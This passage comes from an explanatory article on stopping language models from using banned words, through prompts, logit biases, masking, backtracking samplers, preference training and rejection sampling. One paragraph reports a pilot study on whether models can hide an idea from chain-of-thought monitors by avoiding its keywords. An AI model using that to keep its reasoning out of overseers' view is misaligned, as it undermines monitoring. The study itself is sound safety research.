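| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3–46.7% |

The curve predicts averages well but individual prompts badly. Rana called a prompt a failure if the model's greedy answer contained the forbidden word. Across the 903 prompts in the last row, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the 465 successes but only 0.19 in the 438 failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a prompt fails only if the word stays likely. Even so, the instruction clearly doesn't work like a fixed logit penalty. A penalty of about 2.7 would also take a word from 90% to 39%, but it would do so in every prompt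 where the word started at 90%, whereas the instruction nearly eliminates the word in some prompts and barely affects it in others.

### Where the instruction takes effect

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Rana used a technique called the logit lens to estimate which word the model would output if it stopped after each layer.

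The probability of the forbidden word stays near zero up to layer 21 in every group of prompts. It then diverges in layers 22 to 27 between prompts where the instruction works and prompts where it fails. Without the instruction, high-pressure prompts in both groups end at almost the same probability, 0.93 and 0.94. With the instruction, the successes end at 0.22 and the failures at 0.86.

In the last layer, the feed-forward part adds 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracts 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Together they add about 3 more in failures, which would multiply the word's odds by around twenty if nothing else differed.

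To check that these layers cause the difference, Rana took 250 prompts and copied activations from the baseline run into the run with the instruction, one layer at a time. Copying them in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. In the successes, copying them at layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, because it undid the instruction's effect. In the failures, the same swap at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, because the instruction had changed those activations in a way that made the word more likely.

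The model usually attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not", both when the instruction fails and when it works. The word received more attention in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this difference doesn't separate the two.

### How far the result extends

Rana tested one fairly small model on a task that leaves it little room to comply. If the answer has to be a single word and "Paris" is forbidden, the model cannot correctly name the capital of France without breaking one instruction to satisfy another. Failure is much less common when the model can paraphrase. In *Don't Say It!*, Gemma 3 4B kept to the rules in 91.2% of its Taboo descriptions with prompting alone.

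A developer therefore can't use the formula to predict how often a forbidden word will appear in a product description or an essay. In longer text the word also has many chances to appear, each with its own semantic pressure. The more general finding is that prohibitions work worst on the words a model would otherwise be most likely to use. Rana reran all the experiments after finding errors in the paper's first version, so summaries of that version may give different numbers.

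Newer models show a similar pattern on a related task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked them again with "not" inserted. Among questions they had first answered correctly, the models repeated the same answer in 37% to 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

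Yoon and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in four open models. When negation worked, the models weakened the retrieval of the original answer and promoted another from the same category, such as "Paris" in place of "Madrid". If the weakening was too slight, "Madrid" remained the most likely answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that negation changes a model's calculations even when the final answer is wrong. Neither study tested bans on words, but both suggest that a "not" often affects a model too weakly to change its answer.

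### Whether naming a word makes it more likely

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues reported that people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. Some researchers suspect that language models have the same problem. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) reported that telling some models to avoid a word raised its probability.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) claim to have found this "ironic rebound" in language models. They gave nine open models prompts with a topic, an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep", and up to 1,024 tokens of filler, then measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one. In most of the models, that word was much more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler, and the researchers counted the difference as rebound.

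That comparison can't show that the prohibition caused the effect. A prompt that asked the model to mention sheep would probably also make "sheep" more likely right after the prompt than a thousand tokens later. Mann and colleagues define a second score that uses a neutral prompt without the instruction, but their main results use the comparison with long filler. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, weren't trained to follow instructions. One of the largest, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound. The study measured only probabilities, without generating answers, so it doesn't show how often the models would have used the forbidden words.

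In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared three versions of each prompt. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and either added nothing, told it to include a white bear or told it not to mention one. They then used linear probes to estimate how strongly the concept was present in the activations. Overall, the concept was strongest when requested, weaker when prohibited and far weaker when not mentioned. The scores for requests and prohibitions were sometimes close. At layer 1, with activations averaged over the text, the prohibition scored 0.79, the request 0.76 and the prompt with no mention 0.16.

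The two papers disagree less than their claims suggest, because they use different baselines. Telling a model not to mention a concept makes the concept more prominent inside the model than leaving it out of the prompt does, but usually less prominent than asking for it does. Some of this is unsurprising, since the prohibited word is in the text the model is processing.

Developers are more interested in what the model writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the model named the concept in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt asked for it, 10.0% when the prompt did not mention it, and none when the prompt prohibited it. Prohibition therefore appeared to reduce mentions of the concept, the opposite of a rebound. However, the zero may partly result from their method, because they excluded outputs that named a prohibited concept from their analyses of the prohibition prompts.

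Rana compared the same prompts with and without the prohibition. The prohibition raised the banned word's probability in 27.2% of failures, where the greedy answer contained the word, and in 12.8% of successes, where it didn't. Together these make up about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%, and about 240 of them were successes. Naming the word can therefore backfire, but it usually doesn't, and a rise in probability is often too small to change the answer.

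The risk is greatest for words the model was unlikely to use. Among the 1,004 prompts with a semantic pressure below 0.2, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 2 percentage points in the 942 successes and raised it by an average of 41 points in the 62 failures. Weighted by the number of prompts, these figures give an average rise of a little under one point, compared with an average fall of about 56 points in the group with the highest pressure. In this experiment, prohibiting an unlikely word therefore brought no benefit on average and sometimes introduced the word.

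### Dropping the word but keeping the idea

A model can obey a ban on a word and still write about the same thing. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured the semantic similarity between models' outputs and the prohibited concepts. Outputs written under a prohibition were closer to the concept than outputs from prompts that didn't mention it, though only by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). When the prompt prohibited mention of self-harm, for example, the models often turned to crisis management and safety planning. That might suit a mental-health service, but not a company that wanted to keep the whole subject out of its product.

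The blog post *COT control* describes a pilot study of the same problem in written reasoning. Some models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Safety researchers read these steps for signs of bad behaviour, so they want to know whether a model can hide an idea by avoiding the words for it. The pilot used 150 questions and banned a word central to each answer, such as "moles" in a chemistry problem.

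NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super used the forbidden word or a synonym in all 150 reasoning texts, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B avoided both in 14. Counting synonyms makes this test stricter than the instruction, which banned only the word.

The pilot then measured how close the reasoning came to the forbidden concept. The experimenter first replaced the forbidden word and its close synonyms with a placeholder so that the word itself wouldn't affect the result. A separate program then converted each sentence and the concept into lists of numbers and calculated a distance from their similarity. Sentences that didn't contain these terms averaged a distance of 0.89 to 0.90. At their closest, the 14 clean texts came within about 0.78 of the concept and the others within about 0.65. The post concludes that the thought remained even though the word had disappeared.

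The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The figure of 0.78 comes from the closest point in a long text, while 0.89 is an average over many sentences, so some gap would appear even if nothing unusual was happening. A reader also objected that any correct answer to a chemistry question will stay close to the concepts of chemistry. The experimenter found no comparable dip in a control with irrelevant forbidden words, but staying on topic would produce that result too. The distances also come from one outside program, not from the models' own activations. The pilot does show that a text can pass a keyword search even though its subject hasn't changed.

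### Choosing the wording

Guides to writing prompts often recommend telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid. The best test of this advice partly supports it. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requirements in different words. When a keyword had to appear exactly once, six models complied 77.4% of the time with positive wording, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid".

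Most of the extra failures came from leaving out the keyword, which the model was supposed to use. Across seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% with positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid". The negative wording seems to have discouraged models from using the word even though the full sentence required it. These results therefore don't show that telling a model "do not use X" makes it use X.

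Results for the length of an answer show that the choice between positive and negative isn't the whole explanation. Eleven models had to write an exact number of words, N:

| Instruction | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
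| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The three best instructions all contain the phrase "exactly N words", and two of them are clumsy negative ones. In another experiment, with nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence cut compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as low as the 33.8% for the worst instruction in the table. For output in JSON, a structured data format, however, "avoid" did better than positive wording, with 20.6% compliance compared with 13.1%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the exact construction matters more than whether it is negative. A developer would do better to test several wordings than to rely on a general rule.

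Many prohibitions also have no exact positive equivalent. The shop could replace "Do not use the word 'cheap'" with "Describe our prices as good value", but a text that follows the new instruction could still contain "cheap".

A prompt can also describe the forbidden thing without naming it. Rana suggests "Do not mention any cities" in place of "Do not say Paris", but did not test it. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested such descriptions, for example by prohibiting any allusion to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. These worked as well as naming the concept, but no better. The outputs never mentioned the concept explicitly, and they moved towards it by the same 0.012. A description is also less precise. A ban on all cities excludes Lyon and Marseille, which the developer may have wanted to keep.

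A narrow experiment gives some direct support for telling the model what to do instead. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examined how an assigned persona influenced answers it wasn't supposed to affect in models that imitate users. Telling the model where the persona applied and what to do elsewhere contained this influence in most of 31 cases, while a bare prohibition did so in few. The cases came from only two models, and in one forced-choice task even the better instruction succeeded in only three of five cases.

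*AgentGuard* (2026) uses a template for coding agents in which each rule states when it applies, what not to do, when the action is allowed after all ("Unless") and what to do instead. For the shop, such a rule could read: "In product descriptions, do not call our goods cheap unless you are quoting a customer; write 'good value' instead." The exception allows customer quotes that a plain ban would block by mistake. The template is a sensible way to write a rule, but it is not evidence that models follow the longer version more reliably than a plain ban.

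*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Mistral Vibe separates critical instructions from defaults that other instructions may override. This gives the model a stated order of priority when instructions conflict, which the agent with the forbidden installation lacked. The order is still only text in a prompt, though, and nothing enforces it.

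Each further instruction also makes full compliance less likely. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to twelve requirements at a time, drawn from 36 types that included forbidden words. The models met a single requirement about 71% of the time. When given eight, they met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every model had the same 41% chance of meeting every requirement, models would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so the successes must be concentrated in the stronger models and easier combinations. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven requirements.

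Vasileva mixed requirements as different as paragraph counts and limits on word length, so these figures don't predict what happens with a list of eight forbidden words. They still give a developer a reason to keep the list short and reserve it for words the model overuses. Rana's results for unlikely words also support this.

Some developers put their prohibitions in a rules file that a coding agent reads before it starts work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested such a file with four agents and found that it worked as advice, with an effect that varied by agent. The study also used a gate, a program that checks each action before the agent can take it. In 90 steps with the gate, one agent attempted five forbidden actions, and the gate blocked all five. An error in the experimenter's script also applied the gate to some runs meant to have only the rules file or neither safeguard,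 so the results don't show how many forbidden actions the file alone would have prevented.

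## Suppressing words while the model writes

A developer who controls the program that picks the tokens can suppress words directly instead of instructing the model to avoid them. The program can bias against a token by lowering its logit, mask the token, or backtrack and replace a banned phrase after the model writes it. Biases and masks act on tokens, while backtracking acts on finished words and phrases. This explains most of the differences in how these methods let banned words through and damage the rest of the text.

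### Biasing and masking tokens

A *logit bias* is a number that the program adds to a token's logit at every step. OpenAI's interface accepts token numbers instead of words, so the developer first has to look up how the model's vocabulary divides the word. In the guide's example, a model continues the phrase "Once upon a". Like "Paris", the word "time" has one token with a leading space and another without. With a bias of −100 on both, the model continued with "midnight dreary", as in the opening line of Poe's "The Raven". Every later token depends on the ones before it, so banning one word changed the text from a fairy tale to a poem.

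Many words have no token of their own. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which can consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Masking "cat" blocks the word, but it also blocks every other word that begins with that token, including "cat" itself. Masking "atonic" instead leaves "cat" available, but the model may already have written "cat" on the way to "catatonic" and then has to finish the word some other way.

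A program can reduce the overblocking by tracking how much of a banned word the model has written. Jon, Variš and colleagues did this in English-to-Czech translation in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023). They stored the banned words in a *trie*, a tree whose branches spell out each word token by token. If "catatonic" is banned, such a program penalises "atonic" only when it comes straight after "cat".

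Tracking whole words didn't always give better translations than penalising every token of a banned word wherever that token appeared. In one task, the program had to paraphrase a first translation without reusing its content words. Tracking whole words did slightly better with mild penalties but worse with heavy ones. Under heavy penalties, it scored 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when 30% of the banned words remained. The simpler method scored 32.5 with 32% remaining.

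How much a ban harms the output depends on what else the model could write. Jon and colleagues also tried a strict version, which discarded every candidate translation as soon as it contained a banned word. In the paraphrasing task, BLEU fell from 46.5 to 8.7. In a second task, the program banned only words that were missing from a human reference translation, and BLEU rose to 49.4. Part of that rise came from using the same reference to choose the bans and to help score the result, and another quality score fell slightly. Still, removing doubtful words did far less harm than removing all the words that carried the meaning.

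Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the texts that remain allowed, because the program rescales the probabilities at each step without accounting for how the text can end.

### Spellings and word forms that slip past

Even the strict version left 5% to 9% of the banned words in the translations. The filter compared sequences of tokens, and different tokens can spell the same word. Jon and colleagues found a clear example with another method, in which they trained a model to take a list of banned words as input along with the sentence. The model put a quotation mark before a banned Czech word, which changed the word's tokens so that they no longer matched the banned sequence.

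Related forms caused more leaks. The trained model avoided the exact form of 91% of the banned words, but another 25% of them appeared in a different form, so about a third of the banned words still appeared in some form. For example, "texty" (texts) became "text", and "diskusi" (discussion) appeared in its other spelling, "diskuzi". This model was only under soft pressure, but a mask on exact forms also lets other forms through.

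Jon and colleagues then trained a model on stems instead of exact forms. The share of words that reappeared in a different form fell from 25% to 17%, which they count as a partial success. But the share that reappeared unchanged rose from 9% to 22%, raising the total from 34% to 39%. BLEU also fell, from 38.5 to 36.9.

A mask can close these gaps by banning more tokens. The masking method in *Don't Say It!* takes the stem of each forbidden word and bans every token that begins with the stem. It also bans every token that is a prefix of the stem, so a ban on "catatonic" would cover "cat", "ca" and "c". This prevents the model from assembling the word from smaller pieces.

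The method also blocks words unnecessarily. Across 194 game cards, it banned an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145. It banned 2,171 on the card for "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise. One of that card's forbidden expressions was "per la miseria", and the program also banned "per" (for) and "la" (the) as separate words. The model had to write Italian without two of the language's most common words, and also without "larghezza" (width), which begins with "la".

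### Going back to the start of a phrase

Backtracking avoids most of this because the program waits until the whole banned word or phrase has appeared. Paech and colleagues built their Antislop sampler this way. They use "slop" for words and phrases that models repeat so often that readers recognise the text as machine-written.

To find such patterns, they had each model write 2,000 stories and divided each pattern's frequency by its frequency in human text. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in the human sample. "Heart hammered ribs", a phrase with its small words removed, was 1,192 times as common. They compared phrases with human stories but single words with a general list of word frequencies. The single-word ratios are probably too high, because human novelists also write words like "shimmered" more often than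 journalists do.

The sampler saves each token together with the probabilities of its competitors, and checks the text for banned patterns as it grows. When it finds one, it deletes everything back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability, before rescaling, is

p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s)

The developer sets the strength s between 0 and 1. A strength of 0 changes nothing, 0.2 divides the banned token's probability by 100, and 0.4 divides it by 10,000. Before drawing a token, the sampler applies a filter called *min-p*, which removes every token whose probability is less than a given fraction of the most probable token's. If the sampler draws the banned token again, it keeps the pattern, because otherwise it could keep going back to the same place forever.

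Paech and colleagues illustrate the rule with a user who wants an essay on tapestry weaving. After writing "The art of", the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "Tapestry" and 0.0005 to the next candidate, "Mural". With s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" now has about 5% of that probability, below the 10% that a min-p fraction of 0.1 requires, so the filter removes "Mural" and the sampler writes "Tapestry" despite the ban.

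With s = 0.4, "Tapestry" falls to 0.000099 and "Mural" becomes the more probable of the two. "Tapestry" has about 20% of its probability, which is enough to pass the filter. If these are the only candidates, the results are:

| Strength s | "Tapestry" before rescaling | Chance of "Tapestry", no filter | Chance of "Tapestry", min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 95.2% | 100% |
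| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 0.000000000099 | 0.00002% | 0% |

In a real model, the remaining 0.0095 of the probability belongs to other tokens. If many of them pass the filter, the chance of "Tapestry" at s = 0.4 could be as low as about 1%.

At s = 1, the formula divides the probability by ten billion, so the probability never reaches zero, although the paper describes this setting as complete blocking. The division is the same as lowering the logit by about 23, much less than the 100 that OpenAI's interface allows. If "Tapestry" had been a trillion times as likely as everything else, it would still be a hundred times as likely after the division. The zero in the last row comes from the filter, which removes the word only because another candidate exists.

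In the configuration that Paech and colleagues print, the published software also keeps a banned pattern if no alternative passes its filters. Another setting makes it switch off the filters one by one until it finds a replacement or runs out of candidates. The sampler therefore applies soft pressure by design, though that pressure is very strong at high settings.

This flexibility is an advantage for overused phrases. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories. It let a banned phrase through when the prompt called for a story containing that phrase exactly three times. The same flexibility would be a fault if the banned text were an insult or a dangerous instruction, because a user could get it by asking for it.

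The sampler also accepts regular expressions, so it can ban constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y" whatever X and Y are. In a test with the small model Qwen3-4B, this eliminated the construction. Ordinary entries match only whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't stop "cats".

### Long blocklists compared

Paech and colleagues compared four methods on Gemma 3 12B with lists of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Two of them, the sampler and token banning (a logit bias of −100 on the first token of each pattern), act while the model writes. The other two, DPO and FTPO, train the model to avoid the patterns, so they need no special program afterwards. The model wrote 1,000 stories for each combination of method and list size, and GPT-5 graded them for spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality.

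Token banning did by far the most damage. With 8,000 patterns, the quality score fell to 28 out of 100, from 67.8 for the unmodified model, and the stories were full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent sentences. This is the "catatonic" problem on a large scale, because banning thousands of first tokens also removes most of the words that begin with them. The comparison doesn't include a ban that tracks whole words, as Jon and colleagues' trie does, so it is evidence against banning first tokens, not against masks in general.

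The sampler removed 100% of the patterns and scored slightly above the unmodified model. The trained models removed fewer:

| Method and list size | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
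| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long stories, which were about 30,000 tokens long. Both quality scores come from language models, and Paech and colleagues would like human readers to repeat the test. The sampler's 100% was measured on these stories and isn't guaranteed for others.

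Backtracking is slow because the model has to write the deleted text again, sometimes hundreds of times in one story. A list of 1,000 patterns cut throughput by 69%, so the same text took about three times as long to write. With 8,000 patterns, throughput fell by 96% and writing took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Few developers need to ban 8,000 patterns, and the team's program wastes work by writing text in blocks and checking it only at the end of each block.

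### Training the sampler's choices into the model

To avoid this drawback, Paech and colleagues used the sampler to produce training data. Whenever it goes back, it records the text up to that point, the rejected token and the alternatives that passed the filter. One example begins "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" as the rejected token and "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as the alternatives.

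*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a common way to train on such preferences. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self and widens the lead of a preferred text over a rejected one. When each text differs by only one final token, the denominators of the softmax cancel, and the quantity that training tries to reduce is

L_DPO = log(1 + exp(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)))

Here Δ is the logit of the preferred token minus the logit of the rejected one, Δ_ref is the same gap in the frozen copy, and β is a setting. The loss shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap long after the preferred token has the higher logit. The loss also depends on the two logits only through their gap, so it doesn't keep either of them, or any other token's logit, near its old value.

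*Final token preference optimisation* (FTPO), which Paech and colleagues designed, adds both restraints. It uses all the alternatives at once, and its loss has three parts:

L = L_pref + λ_target · L_target + λ_nontarget · L_nontarget

The first part creates the preference. For each alternative c with a lead of Δ_c over the rejected token,

L_pref = Σ w_c · log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. The default margin m is 2. An alternative that trails "Elara" by 3 gets the full weight of 1. One that leads by 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one that leads by 2 gets no weight, so training stops pushing it. A lead of 2 makes a token about 7.4 times as probable as "Elara". If all four alternatives reach that lead and nothing else competes, "Elara" still has about a 3% probability, so FTPO remains a soft pressure.

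The other two parts limit how far the logits move. L_target applies to the rejected token and its alternatives. It lets each logit move freely by a small amount, then penalises the square of any further movement. L_nontarget penalises any movement in the logits of all other tokens. Both measure logits rather than probabilities because when "Elara" becomes less probable, softmax makes all other tokens more probable, even if their logits stay the same. A penalty on probabilities would therefore apply to thousands of tokens whose logits training hadn't changed.

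Paech and colleagues removed these restraints one at a time, which is the best evidence that they prevent the damage:

| FTPO version | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Average change in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin raised to 16, so the push never stops | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No penalty on the rejected token and alternatives | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
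| Penalty eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

With the margin raised, the model ended up repeating single words. Both weakened versions suppressed more patterns than the default, so a developer who looked only at the suppression rate would have chosen a broken model.

DPO compares better with FTPO than the main results suggest. Paech and colleagues trained with both methods until the model preferred the alternatives in 85% of the examples, but they report that DPO begins to do serious damage at about 40%. In another test, on a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 1 removed 74.7% of the patterns and FTPO removed 94.4%, each with a quality loss of less than 1%.

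Results on other models varied. FTPO removed 89.5% of a list of 1,000 patterns in Mistral Small without loss of quality. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and suppression was lower, at 66.4%.

### Playing Taboo under a ban

*Don't Say It!* shows what models write when the obvious words are banned, using 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. Each card has a target word and a list of forbidden words. Two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, described each target in up to 30 words. GPT-OSS-20B did this both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

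The experimenters compared descriptions written without a ban, with a prompt listing the forbidden words, with the wide mask on stems, and with backtracking. Their version of backtracking checks each finished word, returns to its first token and sets that token's probability to zero at that position. For Gemma they also tested feature suppression, which pushes the model's activations away from directions associated with the forbidden words. A description complied if it contained no forbidden word, no related form and not the target itself:

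| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Masking | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Feature suppression | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Masking removed every forbidden word and related form from both models' descriptions. Most of the remaining failures were leaks of the target word, which neither the list nor the prompt prohibited. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning named the target in 17.5% of its masked descriptions, compared with 12.9% without a ban and 3.1% with the prompt. These leaks accounted for all its failures under masking. With the usual words gone, the target may have been one of the most probable words left.

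The mask worked as designed, but its list omitted the target word, which a developer could add. Because of that omission, the best result for GPT-OSS-20B came from a soft pressure, the prompt combined with reasoning. Backtracking was also slightly less reliable than masking for this model, since up to 1.5% of descriptions written with backtracking still contained a forbidden word or a related form.

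A Taboo description has to avoid the banned words and still let people guess the target. Eight people read descriptions of 80 of the cards and guessed the target 38.1% of the time for masking and backtracking together, 31.0% for feature suppression and 23.4% for prompting. The experimenters suggest that a ban forces the model to use less obvious but more precise wording, while a prompt makes it vague.

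The samples are too small to settle whether one method is better. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63 for masking and backtracking and 15 out of 64 for prompting. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Leaks may also have helped, since the target is easy to guess from a description that names it.

The experimenters also had the two models guess the target, and counted a success if the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most probable tokens. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the success rate was 24.7% with no ban, 21.1% with feature suppression, about 17% with masking or backtracking and 11.3% with prompting. When GPT-OSS-20B guessed, feature suppression did worse than masking and backtracking, but the descriptions written without a ban were still the easiest to guess from and the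 prompted ones the hardest. At least for Gemma's writing, the descriptions lost some information under every method.

All the methods did badly compared with people. When the annotators described cards to one another, the others guessed correctly from 95% of the spontaneous descriptions and 85% of the ones written with time to think. But only 82.1% of the spontaneous descriptions avoided forbidden words and related forms, a lower share than Gemma achieved with a prompt.

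Some of the models' descriptions were fluent but had nothing to do with the target. Under a hard constraint, Gemma described "semolino" (semolina) as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. With feature suppression, it described a pimple. The models also switched to another language in about 6% of the descriptions written under masking or backtracking and in 45% of those written under feature suppression, but never with the prompt alone. Switching languages can also get around a word list, because a list of Italian words doesn't block their English translations.

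### Biases that favour words

A logit bias can also make words more likely. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a microwave recipe site whose text should include the word "microwave". A bias of 1 often had no visible effect, 10 produced the word too often, and 5 worked. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) reports that a method for favouring tokens typical of a chosen trait also works best at moderate strengths. The method adds its bias only to tokens that are already plausible under the model. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, a strength of 1 had little effect, while 2 and 2.5 made the text less fluent and the trait harder to recognise.

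A program can learn the biases instead of relying on trial and error. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, had a model answer many questions and scored the answers. They then raised the logits of tokens that tended to occur in correct answers and lowered the others, after correcting for how probable each token already was. The program adds the resulting fixed list of biases at every step and needs no access to the model's weights.

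The gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, and with a list trained for brevity, its answers became about 8% shorter. The first list mainly favoured digits, mathematical layout and a phrase that ends the answer, and discouraged restating the question. Fine-tuning worked better, especially for brevity, where it halved the length of the answers. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the list applying the same correction regardless of context. It can discourage long explanations in general, but it can't target only the unnecessary steps. When they pushed harder for short answers, the model stopped too early and made more mistakes.

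## Making sure every output passes the test

Masks and logit biases act on tokens, but many requirements concern the whole text. A developer may want every story to end happily or every reply to be valid JSON, and no list of banned tokens can express either requirement. The developer can instead test each complete text y, with b(y) = 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and release only the texts that pass, preferably without changing anything else about them.

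### The ideal result

To exclude trivial solutions such as the one-sentence model, Kim and colleagues define an ideal result that always passes the test and otherwise changes the original model as little as possible. If a(y) is the probability that the original model writes the text y, the ideal distribution is

g(y) = a(y)·b(y) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y)·b(y)

Multiplying by b removes every text that fails the test. Z is the total probability of the texts that pass, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If 20% of the model's outputs pass the test, Z is 0.2 and each text that passes becomes five times as likely.

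The restriction multiplies the probability of every permitted text by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Kim and colleagues imagine a model that is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa. If both sentences pass the test, they keep that ratio under g, so the restriction doesn't make the model less accurate about potatoes. A method whose outputs all pass the test but that changes such ratios can damage qualities the test doesn't check.

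### Drawing until a text passes

*Rejection sampling* samples from g exactly. The model writes a complete text and the program tests it. If the text fails, the program discards it and the model starts again. The chance of releasing a particular text y is a(y)·b(y) in every round, so the released texts follow g. The method works with any test and needs no access to the logits or weights.

If a fraction Z of drafts pass, rejection sampling needs an average of 1/Z drafts per text. When 99% pass, that is about 1.01 drafts, so enforcing a ban on something the model rarely writes takes very little extra compute. When only 0.23% pass, it is about 435 drafts. The user also has to wait for a complete draft before seeing anything.

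The developer must decide what happens when no draft passes. One option is to stop after a fixed number of attempts and show a prepared message that passes the test. Every output then still passes, and the method departs from g only when every attempt fails. If half the drafts pass and the limit is ten attempts, all ten will fail about once in 1,000 cases.

### How masking distorts the result

Masking needs only one draft, but it can produce a very different distribution. Suppose the model begins half its texts with opening A and half with opening B, and that 1% of its continuations of A would pass the test, compared with 99% of its continuations of B. Permitted texts that begin with A then have a total probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and those that begin with B have 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Under g, therefore, 1% of texts begin with A and 99% with B.

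A mask leaves the openings at 50/50 because both can still lead to a permitted text. It then forces every text that began with A into the few continuations that pass. All the outputs satisfy the test, but half of them begin with A, when only one in a hundred should.

Kim and colleagues use the example of banning the word "malaria". A sentence that opens by saying mosquitoes raise the risk of something is likely to continue with that word, so g produces the opening less often. A mask leaves the opening as frequent as before and blocks "malaria" only when the model reaches that point.

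A mask that checks one token at a time can leave a model with no good continuation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can comply until it has written "a 30-yr fixed mortg". It cannot add "age" without breaking the rule, and "mortg" is not a word. The mask allowed each token because no word had yet become too long.

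### Training a model to pass more often

A model trained to sample from g directly would need neither masks nor discarded drafts, but Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient model can do this in general. They consider texts that contain a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, which a program can quickly check. Only correctly solved puzzles have a nonzero probability under g, so an unsolvable puzzle never appears.

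If a language model matched g exactly, anyone could tell whether a puzzle was solvable by checking whether the model gave it a probability above zero. Language models compute such probabilities quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no quick method can decide every puzzle of this type. The proof depends on this assumption, known as P ≠ NP.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every model and every test, but particular tests can still be easy. For example, if the text only has to begin with certain words, the program can supply them and let the model continue as usual. However, Kim and colleagues know of no method that matches g exactly, even when the test only bans a single word, and they doubt that such a method exists.

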